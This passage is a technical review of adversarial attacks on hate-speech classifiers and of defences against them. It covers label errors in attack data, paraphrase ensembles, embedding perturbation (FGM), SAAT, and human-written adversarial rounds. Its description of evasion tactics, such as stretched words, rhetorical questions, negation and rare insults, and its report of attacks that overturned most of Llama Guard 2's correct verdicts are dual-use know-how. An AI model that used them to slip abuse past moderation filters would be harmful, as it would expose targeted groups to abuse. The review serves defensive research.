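ToxicTrap keeps the original label even when a replacement removes the insult, as "wild" does in the tweet about a band's arena tour. Other sources of synonyms gave "lousy", "stinky" and "foul" for the same tweet, which all still disparage the tour. "Wild" came from a language model that predicts which words could fill a gap, and a compliment often fits as well as an insult. In another tweet, the same model replaced an insult with "child". One program that used a thesaurus made a different mistake,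 replacing a slur that also had an everyday meaning with a synonym of that meaning.

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) ran 25 versions of these attacks on three classifiers to find out how common such errors are, and collected about 937,000 altered texts. One attack turned "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle" into a sentence about "capable geeks". Human raters judged 88.5% of a sample of 200 altered texts to be toxic, so about one in nine had a wrong label. The attacks may not have caused all of these errors, because some of the original comments were probably mislabeled already.

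The effect of a wrong label is easiest to see in a logistic regression. If *p* is the predicted probability of toxicity and *y* is the label (1 for toxic), the loss changes with the weight of word *i* as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=(p-y)\,x_i$$

Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to this value. The tweet classifier gave the "wild" version a score of 0.908, apparently for the harmless class, so *p* was at most about 0.09. With *y* set to 1, the error is about 0.91, and training raises the weight of every word in the tweet, including "wild", "arena" and "tour". An ordinary toxic text that the model already scores at 0.95 has an error of 0.05, so the mislabelled tweet changes the weights about 18 times as much.

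The same output error drives training in a transformer, even though a transformer doesn't store one weight per word. If the text contains no insult to connect with the label, the model can reduce its loss only by treating harmless words as signs of hate speech or by memorizing the tweet. If the remaining words name a minority, the model may learn to flag mentions of that minority, which hate speech classifiers already do too often.

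A few such examples probably do little damage, since many correctly labelled texts contain "wild" and counteract them. The problem may grow if a defender repeats the cycle of attacking and retraining. Once the model recognises insults that are only disguised, they no longer produce successful attacks. Replacements that remove the insult still change the model's prediction, as they should, so they make up a larger share of the new training data.

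### Filtering the attacks, and adding harmless ones

Zhu and colleagues tried to remove the bad examples automatically. They discarded duplicates, ungrammatical sentences and text that a classifier labeled unnatural, and kept only the examples that two other models both classified as toxic. About 265,000 examples remained, and human raters judged 94.2% of a new sample of 200 to be toxic.

The final check removed 137,000 texts, but the human ratings before and after it imply that roughly three quarters of them were toxic after all. At least one of the two models had failed to classify those texts as toxic, so they may have been among the most useful training examples.

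Zhu and colleagues then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on ordinary Jigsaw comments plus various sets of attacks. They tested it on two fixed sets of adversarial examples, one of toxic comments altered to look harmless and the other of harmless comments altered until a classifier flagged them.

| Attacks added to the training data | Altered toxic comments missed | Altered harmless comments flagged |
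|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| Unfiltered toxic attacks | 16.6% | 76.3% |
| Filtered toxic attacks | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| Filtered toxic and harmless attacks | 12.7% | 65.5% |
| The same, with harmless attacks repeated for balance | 16.3% | 53.0% |

Filtering halved the share of wrong labels, from about 12% to 6%, but made little difference to the classifiers' performance. It reduced one classifier's misses by two points, on test examples that had passed the same filter, and a second classifier did no better with it.

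Adding altered harmless comments to the training data had a much larger effect. When every adversarial example in the training data was toxic, the model learned to treat odd wording as evidence of toxicity, and its false alarm rate on altered harmless text rose from 56% to 76%. With enough altered harmless comments added, that rate fell to 53%, and the model still missed only 16% of the altered toxic comments. ToxicTrap attacks only toxic texts, so the classifiers that Bespalov and colleagues retrained may have picked up the same bias. Gröndahl and colleagues had avoided it by altering both hateful and harmless texts.

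Attacks in both directions can tip the balance the other way. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and counted every wrong verdict as a success. Changing "the USA" to "the us" in a complaint about the immigration system, for instance, made a classifier call it toxic. They retrained the classifiers with one attacked text for every three ordinary ones. On attacked Jigsaw comments, BERT's accuracy rose from zero to 66%. (It started at zero because the test contained only comments that had fooled the original model.)

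The Jigsaw result is weak evidence of protection against people who disguise insults. Only about one in ten of the attacked comments was toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored about 90%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also reached 66% without retraining by switching off two attention heads, small parts of the network that combine information from different words, even though their own analysis found that these heads serve mainly to detect toxicity.

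For RoBERTa, their test on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, was better balanced, with about 45% toxic examples. Retraining raised accuracy from zero to 59%, but labeling every example harmless would have scored about 55%.

### Scoring many wordings of one post

A retrained classifier still judges a post by a single wording, so an evader needs to find only one wording that gets past it. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with a check on several wordings. A language model rewords each post *N* times without changing its meaning, and the classifier scores the original and the rewordings. The average score is used to classify the post. "I would love to send you to heaven today" might get past a classifier, but some of its rewordings will probably state the threat more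 plainly.

Chai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of a correct verdict:

$$P(\text{correct})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the scores for different wordings, and δ is the distance between their expected average and the decision threshold. More rewordings make the average steadier and so raise the bound. For example, with invented values of σ = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and nine rewordings, the bound is 0.775.

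The bound requires the expected average to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If a classifier misses an insinuation however it is worded, averaging over more rewordings only makes the wrong verdict more certain. The bound also requires the errors for different wordings to be independent, which is doubtful when one classifier scores ten versions of the same sentence. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average in this example is 5.5 times as large, and the bound drops below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

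The full system has five classifiers (BERT and four related models), each of which scores every wording. A small neural network weights each score. It starts from a rule that gives a score less weight if the classifiers disagree about that wording, or if that classifier's scores vary a lot between wordings.

Training alternates between the five classifiers and the weighting network, with one part fixed while the other trains. Chai and colleagues attack two separate sets of training texts and use one set for each part. If both parts trained on the same texts, the weighting network would learn from the classifiers' performance on examples they had already learned, and would rely on them too much. Chai and colleagues call this iterative adversarial training, but as they describe it, the attacks take place before the alternation begins and only the training is repeated.

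They tested the approach on hate speech, extremist posts and rumours. The detailed figures in the main text are for rumours, using 6,425 tweets about news events. The table gives attack success rates before the weighting network and the alternating training are added.

| Attack | BERT, no defence | BERT, adversarial training | BERT with rewordings | Five classifiers with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
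| Altered characters | 56.9% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| Synonyms | 58.3% | 48.7% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Phrases reworded by a language model | 43.6% | 39.7% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes at several levels | 75.0% | 63.4% | 31.9% | 19.7% |

Adversarial training alone helped by only 4 to 12 points, far less than on the Davidson tweets, although the texts and attacks are too different for a close comparison. Rewording the post helped much more. This result may overstate how well rewording would work against a determined evader, because standard attack programs aren't designed for a detector that rewords its input. An adapted attack would search for a message that evades the detector in most of its rewordings.

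On the kinds of attack used in training, the full system's F1 was 84.9%. Replacing its five classifiers with a single one lowered F1 by 7 to 11 points, depending on the classifier. F1 was 80.3% without adversarial training and 83.3% with ordinary adversarial training of the five classifiers alone, so the new alternating scheme added less than two points. Retraining on attacks still helps a detector that has other defences, but it helps less than those defences do.

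These results may not carry over fully to hate speech. A tweet can spread a rumour in almost any wording, but an insult may depend on one word. If a language model softens that word, it also removes the evidence, so the defence would have the label problem too. The hate speech collection also has only 100 test comments, so a single comment shifts the accuracy by one percentage point.

### What the search costs

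Random perturbation doesn't require running the classifier, while ToxicTrap ran it about 48 times for each text. That is practical for a single attack, since searching the toxic comments in the Jigsaw test set took about 16 minutes. The training set has eight times as many toxic comments, so one pass over them would take roughly two hours at the same speed.

The slower search took about four and a half hours on the same test comments, compared with 16 minutes for the greedy attack. After retraining, the greedy attack took an hour because the program had to try more changes before it succeeded or gave up. A defender who repeats the loop therefore needs more computing time for each round as the classifier improves.

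Attacks on harmless comments did much to limit false alarms, but they take the most computing time to find. Zhu and colleagues report that running 20 versions of ToxicTrap took about 30 hours on the toxic Jigsaw test comments and 406 hours (17 days) on the harmless ones. There are about 20 times as many harmless comments, but they also produced far fewer successful attacks.

Unlike retraining, the system that Chai and colleagues built requires extra computation for every post it checks. Five classifiers each score the post and nine rewordings of it, which takes 50 classifier runs, and a language model has to write the rewordings. The researchers consider this practical. A large platform might sensibly reserve the procedure for posts whose first score is close to the threshold, but it could then miss posts disguised well enough to score far below it.

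It is unclear whether searching for perturbations improves hate speech classifiers enough over random noise to justify the extra computation. Bespalov and colleagues did not train a comparison classifier on random alterations, which might have produced some of the fall from 72% to 11% with almost no extra computation. Chosen typos do far more damage than random ones, which suggests that they also make better training examples, but finding them word by word is slow. Gradient steps on a model's embeddings avoid that search.

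## Training on perturbed embeddings

An attack program has to try replacement words one by one because there are no intermediate values between words. The numbers in an embedding, however, can change by any amount. One backward pass through the network calculates how the loss responds to a small change in each number, which shows how to change every embedding in a post to increase the loss. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the model's parameters.

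Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) brought this idea from image recognition to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Researchers usually call the procedure the fast gradient method (FGM).

### One step along the gradient

Let *s* be the embeddings of all the tokens in a post, joined into one long vector, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *s*:

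$$g=\nabla_s L(\theta,s,y)$$

Each entry of *g* is the rate at which the loss rises when the matching number in *s* increases. For a small change *r*, the new loss is approximately

$$L(\theta,s+r,y)\approx L(\theta,s,y)+g\cdot r$$

The most damaging change of length ε or less is the one that maximizes *g* · *r*. This product equals ‖*g*‖ ‖*r*‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when *r* points in the same direction as *g* and has the full length ε:

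$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Training then minimizes the loss on both versions of the post, with λ as the weight of the perturbed one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,s,y)+\lambda\,L(\theta,s+r,y)\big]$$

FGM recalculates *r* at every training step, so the perturbations always target the current model. It approximates the inner maximization of the worst-case formula with a single gradient step instead of a search.

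Take an invented classifier with two-number embeddings and a post that consists of the word "idiot", whose embedding is (0.6, 0.1). The toxicity score is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3s_1+4s_2+b)}}$$

with *b* = 0 at first, which gives 0.90. The correct label is "toxic", so the loss is −ln 0.90, or 0.11. The gradient is (*p* − 1) × (3, 4), or about (−0.3, −0.4), and its length is 0.5. If ε is also 0.5, then *r* = (−0.3, −0.4), and the perturbed embedding is (0.3, −0.3). The score falls to 0.43 and the loss rises to 0.85. A step of the same length at right angles to the gradient, (0.4, −0.3), would leave the score at 0.90. One training step on both versions, with λ and the learning rate set to 1, raises the score of the original embedding to 0.95 and that of the perturbed one to 0.62.

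The linear approximation predicted that the loss would rise by 0.25, but it rose by 0.75 because the loss curves upward over a step this long. In this simple classifier, *r* still raises the loss more than any other step of the same length. In a transformer, the gradient also changes direction along the way, so a single step can miss the worst perturbation.

In high dimensions, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient. A post of twenty tokens in the smaller BERT has 15,360 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.008, so a random step has less than 1% of the effect of an FGM step of the same length. It also lowers the loss as often as it raises it. Miyato and colleagues made this argument and tested it on film reviews, where every form of adversarial training gave better results than every form of random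 noise. However, they measured errors on ordinary reviews, so the test doesn't show which kind of training protects better against an attack.

### Vectors that match no word

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens occupies only 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional embedding space, so a gradient step almost always ends at a point that matches no token. Miyato and colleagues reasoned that an attacker, who presumably can't reach the embedding layer, could never submit such an input. They therefore proposed the method as a regularizer, a technique that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, rather than as a defence. Their best-performing variant needs no labels and trains the model to give the same output with and without the perturbation. It lowered the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%.

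FGM can still protect against an actual word swap if the new word's embedding is close to the old one's, as a synonym's may be. It protects less well against misspellings. BERT keeps "nature" as one token but splits "natuee" into three, which also moves every later word two places along. FGM never changes the number of tokens, so it can't reproduce this shift at any value of ε.

A large ε also brings back the problem of wrong labels. In the film-review model without adversarial training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words appear in similar sentences. A perturbation long enough to reach every synonym of an insult might also reach a compliment, which would keep the insult's label.

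A model can make any perturbation of fixed length insignificant by learning very large embeddings. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalizing the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### HABERTOR

*HABERTOR* (Tran, Hu and colleagues, 2020) made early use of FGM for hate speech. The model is a smaller relative of BERT, with 26 million parameters instead of 110 million, and was pretrained on Yahoo comments instead of books and Wikipedia. Tran and colleagues trained it on 1.4 million comments from Yahoo News and Yahoo Finance, 7% of them hateful.

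FGM normally multiplies the whole gradient direction by a single number, ε, which the developer has to choose. HABERTOR changes only this step, learning a separate ε for each dimension within fixed limits, so training can perturb some dimensions more strongly than others. An extra term in the loss favours larger values of ε.

Adversarial training raised F1 on ordinary Yahoo comments from 65.0 to 66.2. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless comments, the share of hateful comments the classifier missed fell from 25.8% to 25.1%. The improvement is small but probably real, because the test set had about 286,000 comments. In a separate comparison, skipping the initial training on unlabelled comments lowered F1 by 4.1 points. The learned ε gave an F1 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than a single hand-tuned one in all ten comparisons, which covered five model sizes and two other datasets.

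All these tests used ordinary text. *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining* (Omar and Mohaisen, 2022) credits HABERTOR with better robustness against attacks, but Tran and colleagues did not test it against any. Their results support using FGM as a regularizer, as Miyato and colleagues had recommended.

### When hateful posts are rare

Adversarial training can make a classifier miss more hate speech if the training data contain little of it. Zhang, Tian and colleagues try to solve this problem in *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection* (*INFORMS Journal on Computing*). Their method, SAAT, combines adversarial training, extra weight for the rare class and a technique for separating the two classes more clearly.

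The table compares it with ordinary training and with two standard forms of adversarial training. FGSM closely resembles FGM but uses only the sign of each gradient entry. PGD takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. The attacks replaced words, and the attacker could read the classifier's parameters. Latent Hatred is a collection of mostly implicit hate speech. ToxiGen is machine-written and has about as many toxic statements as harmless ones.

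| Training | Recall under attack, Davidson tweets | Attack success rate, Davidson tweets | Recall under attack, Latent Hatred | Recall under attack, ToxiGen | Training time, Davidson tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.490 | 72.7% | 0.272 | 0.296 | 15 min |
| FGSM | 0.052 | 51.7% | 0.097 | 0.356 | 28 min |
| PGD | 0.085 | 35.4% | 0.133 | 0.364 | 158 min |
| SAAT | 0.775 | 15.9% | 0.615 | 0.383 | 158 min |

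On the tweets, training with FGSM or PGD reduced the attack success rate but made the classifier practically useless. With FGSM, the classifier caught only about 5% of hateful posts under attack. The attack success rate does not reflect this because it excludes posts that the classifier misses without an attack. Harmless posts dominate the average loss in these data, so when perturbations make many posts hard to classify, labeling the uncertain ones harmless is the easiest way to keep the loss low. On the balanced ToxiGen data, both methods raised recall.

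An obvious remedy is to give each hateful post more weight in the loss. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) found that this does not work well with adversarial training, largely because the features of the classes overlap too much. Zhang and colleagues add an argument about overfitting. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. A high value means that good results on the training data say little about new data. For *N* posts with weights ω, their bound on it is

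$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \omega_i^2}}{N}\,(B+L\varepsilon)$$

*B* is the largest output the model can give for an unperturbed post, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. Larger weights and larger perturbations both raise the bound. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful and that each counts nine times as much as a harmless one. The first factor rises from 0.032 to 0.095. Part of this increase comes from the larger total weight, but after the weights are rescaled to average 1, the factor is still 0.053, the same as for 360 unweighted posts. The classifier then depends heavily on the 100 hateful posts and can memorize their peculiarities.

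SAAT's answer is semantic aggregation, which moves the average features of the two classes further apart and makes posts within each class cluster more tightly. For a simplified model with one cluster per class, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the error rate under attack:

$$\text{error}\ \le\ \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\sigma^2}{(\gamma-\lVert w\rVert\,\varepsilon)^2}$$

Here σ is the spread of the class, γ is its margin (how far its average post scores on the correct side of the decision threshold), *w* is the classifier's weight vector and ε is the largest shift an attack can cause in the features. With invented values of ‖*w*‖ = 1, σ = 0.5, γ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 11%. If aggregation reduces σ to 0.4 and raises γ to 2.5, the limit drops to 4%.

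Removing aggregation from SAAT lowered recall under attack from 0.596 to 0.189 on Latent Hatred, and from 0.711 to 0.394 on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. On ToxiGen, removing it barely changed recall (0.365 with aggregation and 0.362 without). Zhang and colleagues note that ToxiGen contains few hateful keywords and many negations, which suggests implicit hatred. But aggregation helped a lot on Latent Hatred, so class balance seems the better explanation.

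The main figures for the Davidson tweets need to be read with caution, because the FGSM and SAAT classifiers were apparently tested on different mixes of posts. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of hateful posts in a test set, and the reported values imply a share of about 47% for FGSM but 30% for SAAT.

SAAT also did worse against standard attack programs. Zhang and colleagues ran TextBugger, TextFooler, HotFlip and BAE on eight datasets. In only 18 of the 32 combinations of attack and dataset did the attack succeed less often against SAAT than against all four competing transformer classifiers, although the competitors had no adversarial training. On the Davidson tweets, TextBugger succeeded 33% of the time against SAAT and at least 49% against the others. HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its changes, succeeded 30% of the time against SAAT but only 17% against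 the best competitor.

### Three defences compared

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested FGM alongside augmentation with attacked texts on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for Jigsaw and ToxiGen. Their attack takes gradient steps in embedding space and then replaces each perturbed vector with the nearest token, so it produces text that someone could post.

The third defence requires no retraining. Each of the two models has 144 attention heads. Furniturewala and Zubiaga set the output of each head to zero in turn and measured the loss on attacked texts. They then switched off the two heads whose removal reduced this loss the most. The table gives accuracy on clean texts first and on attacked texts second.

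| Classifier | No defence | Two heads off | FGM | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 66.0% | 95.0% / 42.7% | 88.7% / 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 82.9% / 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 29.8% | 86.9% / 38.7% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

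FGM slightly raised clean accuracy in all four cases, as expected of a regularizer. Augmentation lowered clean accuracy on Jigsaw by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa, but did not lower it on ToxiGen. Only 7.9% of comments in Jigsaw's natural mix are toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would score about 92%, more than either augmented classifier. Missing every toxic comment would not account for all of the augmented classifiers' errors, so BERT must have wrongly flagged at least 3% of all comments and RoBERTa at least 8%.

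Most of the attacked Jigsaw comments are harmless, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score at least 88% on BERT's set and 76% on RoBERTa's, more than any defence in the table.

Switching off heads seems to work on Jigsaw mainly by making the classifier flag fewer comments. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga raised the toxic share of the attacked comments from 10% to 90%, RoBERTa's gain shrank from 87 points to 10, and BERT's from 67 to 7. These figures imply a gain of about 97 points for RoBERTa and 74 for BERT on harmless comments, and practically none on toxic ones, so the defence would do little to catch disguised insults. It also lowered BERT's accuracy by 10 points and RoBERTa's by 20 on ordinary Jigsaw text with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. On ToxiGen, it helped with both toxic and harmless text.

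### The collapse on Jigsaw

FGM's Jigsaw scores in the table come from the best epoch (pass through the training data) of an unstable training run. BERT's accuracy on attacked comments rose to 42.7% after the third epoch, fell to 10.9% after the fourth and 6.0% after the fifth, and was only 11% to 20% in the second half of training. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% after the first epoch to 12.4% after the second. Accuracy on clean comments stayed at roughly 94%, so a developer tracking only that figure would have missed these drops. Furniturewala and Zubiaga appear to have chosen the best epoch by its score on the same attacked texts, which inflates FGM's results.

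They attribute the collapse to the classifiers' dependence on a single head. Removing one head lowered BERT's score by 5 points and RoBERTa's by 12 on a balanced set of ordinary Jigsaw comments, while no head mattered nearly as much on ToxiGen, where FGM training remained fairly stable. They say the gradients through this head dominate the FGM perturbations, and the model comes to rely on it too much. This is plausible, but they don't report how the model's reliance on the head changed during FGM training. Overfitting could also explain the collapse, since Miyato and colleagues had found that models can eventually overfit even the task of resisting perturbations.

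### Differences between targeted groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga report results by targeted group only for the defence that switches off heads. On attacked Jigsaw comments, BERT's accuracy rose by 90 points for those about Hindus, 57 for those about white people and 50 for those about Black people. The figure for Hindus is based on fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, the gain was 41 to 43 points for statements about Native Americans, and as little as 10 for statements about Chinese people.

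They conclude that the attacks exploit particular heads for particular groups. The unequal gains on Jigsaw may have a simpler explanation. If the defence restores correct predictions only for harmless comments, a group gains less when more of the attacked comments about it are toxic. Equal gains would then not have shown that the groups were equally protected from disguised abuse.

### Old attacks on the defended classifiers

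Furniturewala and Zubiaga do not report attacking any of the defended classifiers again. The percentages in their comparison are consistent with test sets of 503, 242, 512 and 450 texts, about a tenth of the attacks that had fooled each original classifier. Because these texts had all fooled the original classifier, almost any change to it is likely to look like an improvement.

A fair comparison would include an undefended classifier retrained with a different random seed. Si and colleagues trained one on film reviews, and it scored 45% on old attacks, higher than three of the four FGM scores. The datasets and attacks differ, so FGM may still have helped, but there is no good evidence that it would protect a classifier against a new attack.

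Furniturewala and Zubiaga's results for Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters, varied widely with the test. Attacks made for BERT and RoBERTa overturned between 1.8% and 14.6% of its correct verdicts, though the figure was 31% to 42% among toxic ToxiGen statements. When they attacked Llama Guard 2 directly on 2,000 ToxiGen statements, they counted 80% as successes. Its accuracy before the attack was only 69%, so some of these statements may have been errors already. Even if the successes included all of those earlier errors, the attack overturned about 70% of its correct verdicts.

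## Training on examples people write to fool the model

Attack programs and gradient steps start from an existing post and make small changes to it. People can write new posts, using irony, insinuation and other devices that no list of replacement words contains. In dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC), annotators write texts to fool a classifier, researchers retrain the classifier on those texts, and the annotators then try to fool the new version. A new text has no original post to take a label from, so people also have to decide whether it is hateful.

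### One round of collection

In Dinan and colleagues' version, a crowdworker in a chat window tries to write a message that is not OK but that the classifier will mark as OK. "OK" means acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the worker has just met online. The worker sees the classifier's verdict and gets a second try if the message is flagged. After "you're an idiot" fails, the worker might try "I've met sharper spoons" (an invented example). Each success adds a point to the on-screen score, up to five. The points don't affect pay, although workers could get a bonus for good effort. Half of the time, the worker also sees a suggested topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, which is meant to make the messages more varied.

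*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source website that later projects used to collect texts written to fool a classifier. The website shows the classifier's label and its probability, and can highlight the words that most influenced the result. Annotators can also explain why they think a text fooled the model.

Other people then check the writer's label, because a writer could otherwise "fool" the classifier just by calling a harmless text hateful. When Vidgen and colleagues collected hate speech on Dynabench, one person checked every text in the first round. In later rounds, three to five other annotators judged each newly written text that had fooled the classifier. They could accept the label, reject it or flag the text as unrealistic, and an expert reviewed the text if two of them objected. Dinan and colleagues instead relied on the worker's own judgement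 of what was offensive.

Retraining combines the new texts with all the earlier data, which can be so much larger that the new texts have little effect. Vidgen and colleagues had about 469,000 entries from public datasets and about 8,000 new training texts per round. They tried repeating the new texts different numbers of times, up to at least 100, and kept the number that worked best on a separate validation set. In the second round that number was 100, so the repeated texts made up more than half of the training data. The retrained classifier then replaces the old one on the website, and the next round begins.

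Each round tends to cost more than the last, because more attempts fail. In the experiment by Dinan and colleagues, 74% of workers' messages got past the classifier in the first round, but only 18% did in the third. At those rates, 1,000 successful messages take about 1,350 attempts in the first round and 5,500 in the third. Kiela and colleagues report that one example in an adversarial dataset for another language task cost about $1, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets.

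The collected texts also depend on which classifier the annotators were trying to fool. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several models at once, but concede that the texts still might not help future models.

### With and without a classifier to beat

Extra training data might help even if nobody wrote it to fool a classifier. To separate the effect of more data from the effect of writing it to fool the model, Dinan and colleagues collected two sets of 3,000 offensive messages. Workers wrote the first set in three rounds, each producing 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier. They wrote the second set with no classifier to beat. For every offensive message, the researchers added nine harmless ones taken from friendly small talk.

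The table gives F1 on the offensive class. Every classifier is a version of BERT that also trained on Wikipedia comments, and each test set has 100 offensive messages and 900 harmless ones.

| Messages added to the training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 ordinary | 51.7 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 3,000 ordinary | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
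| Adversarial, rounds 1 and 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Adversarial, rounds 1 to 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The zeros are an artefact of selection, since an offensive message counted in a round only if those classifiers missed it.

On the third-round messages, the classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 59.9, and the one trained on the same number of ordinary messages scored 13.7. The first caught 50 of the 100 offensive messages, and the second caught 8. The first also had higher precision (75% against 47%), so its improvement did not come from flagging more messages indiscriminately.

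This comparison somewhat favors adversarial training, because a third of the adversarial training messages came from the same round as the test. The classifier trained only on the first adversarial round gives a stricter comparison, because it had not seen any third-round messages or helped select them. It scored 32.1, while the classifier trained on as many ordinary messages scored 12.3. Tripling the ordinary messages raised that only to 13.7. Adversarial messages therefore seem to be better training data against later attacks, but the first-round classifier still missed 78 of the 100 offensive messages.

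Each round was also a new attack on the classifier. Workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5 against the original classifier, 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. Scores fell because retraining made the classifier harder to fool, not simply because workers ran out of ideas. The original classifier would have missed 83% of third-round submissions, while the version retrained on two rounds missed 19%.

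After a third round of training, F1 fell from 79.0 to 78.2 on the first-round test and from 64.4 to 62.1 on the second-round test. Kiela and colleagues warn of a cycle in which annotators concentrate on a model's newest weakness and retraining makes the model worse at handling older ones. With only 100 offensive messages per test, these drops are too small to establish that this cycle occurred, but they support their advice to keep testing on every earlier round.

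### How the language changed

Workers trying to fool a classifier swore much less and used the word "not" more often. Profanity from a word list appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages, 2.6% of the adversarial ones from the first round and 1.2% of those from the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages, 5.8% of the first-round ones and 9.8% of the third-round ones.

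Dinan and colleagues also had people classify 100 ordinary and 100 first-round adversarial messages without knowing which were which. Besides more figurative language, the adversarial messages had more negation (23% against 12%) and more often required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%), such as knowing that many cultures find eating cats offensive. With samples this small, chance could account for some of these differences. The adversarial messages were also closer to hate speech, with less bullying (28% against 60%) and more attacks on protected groups (25% against 16%).

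One weakness of the design is that nobody tried to write harmless messages that the classifier would flag. The harmless examples were small talk, so a classifier could learn to treat negation or an odd comparison as a sign of abuse. Attack programs that alter only toxic texts can cause the same problem.

In a further round, workers had to add an offensive reply to an existing conversation. Their average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, although they faced the best classifier so far. When someone said they preferred reading to cooking, one worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count, which is insulting only in context. After training on such replies, BERT reached an F1 of 59.0 when given only the reply and 66.4 when also given the conversation, with a marker separating the two. The F1 of the simpler fastText classifier fell from 37.1 to 23.6 when the conversation was added, probably because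 fastText averages all the words together.

### Four rounds of guided writing

Vidgen and colleagues hired and trained 20 annotators instead of using crowdworkers, because hate speech is harder to define than a message that would be out of place in a friendly chat. The annotators wrote hateful texts that the classifier might miss and harmless texts that it might flag. Vidgen and colleagues also kept texts that failed to fool the classifier, so their target models don't automatically score zero on the dataset.

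The resulting dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the entries were contrastive examples. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Round | Guidance to annotators | Entries that fooled the model | Agreement on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use your own ideas and the model's feedback | 54.7% | Not reported |
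| 2 | Exploit 22 listed weaknesses | 34.3% | 0.815 |
| 3 | Adapt hateful posts found online | 27.8% | 0.55 |
| 4 | Do the same for one assigned group, and look for difficult harmless text about it | 27.7% | 0.52 |

These totals are more reliable than the separate rates for hateful and harmless entries, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which rate is which.

The list of suggestions for the second round came from earlier research. For hateful texts, the suggestions were to stretch words or space out their letters, ask rhetorical questions, choose rare insults and include positive words such as "love". For harmless texts, they were to quote hate to condemn it, swear without attacking anyone, and insult individuals or objects ("this cup is totally rubbish").

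Some annotators reused one sentence pattern and changed only the name of the group. They wanted to cover many groups, and reusing a pattern that exposed a weakness also raised their success rate. A classifier can learn such a pattern from a few copies without learning much else about hate speech, so Vidgen and colleagues banned these templates. Some annotators trying to follow the list had also written things nobody would post, so the team updated the instructions to emphasise realism.

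The second round also showed that the classifier had partly learned individual annotators' habits. It performed well when the same people had written the training and test texts, but much worse when Vidgen and colleagues held out some annotators' texts. They then arranged the test sets so that about half of each came from people with no texts in the training data. On second-round texts, the final classifier's macro F1 was 85.3 on the validation set, which contains only texts by annotators who also wrote training texts, and 78.0 on the test set. For the third round, the scores were 77.5 and 75.9. Some of the difference between validation and test scores may instead come from the use of validation data to choose training settings.

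Agreement fell as the annotators turned to real posts. Vidgen and colleagues link this to the growing share of "animosity", their term for implicit or subtle abuse, which rose from 15% of hateful entries in the second round to 24% in the third and 29% in the fourth. People disagree more about insinuations than about threats. The agreement figure also counts a text as a disagreement if someone flagged it as unrealistic, so it measures more than disputes about hatefulness. Still, a classifier can't be expected to match labels that trained people disagree about, which probably limits the scores on the later rounds.

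### Was the classifier harder to fool?

Annotators fooled the first classifier with 54.7% of their entries and the last with 27.7%. In each round they wrote new entries to fool the current version, so the drop is better evidence of improvement than a score on old examples. But other things also changed between rounds, so the classifier may not account for the whole drop.

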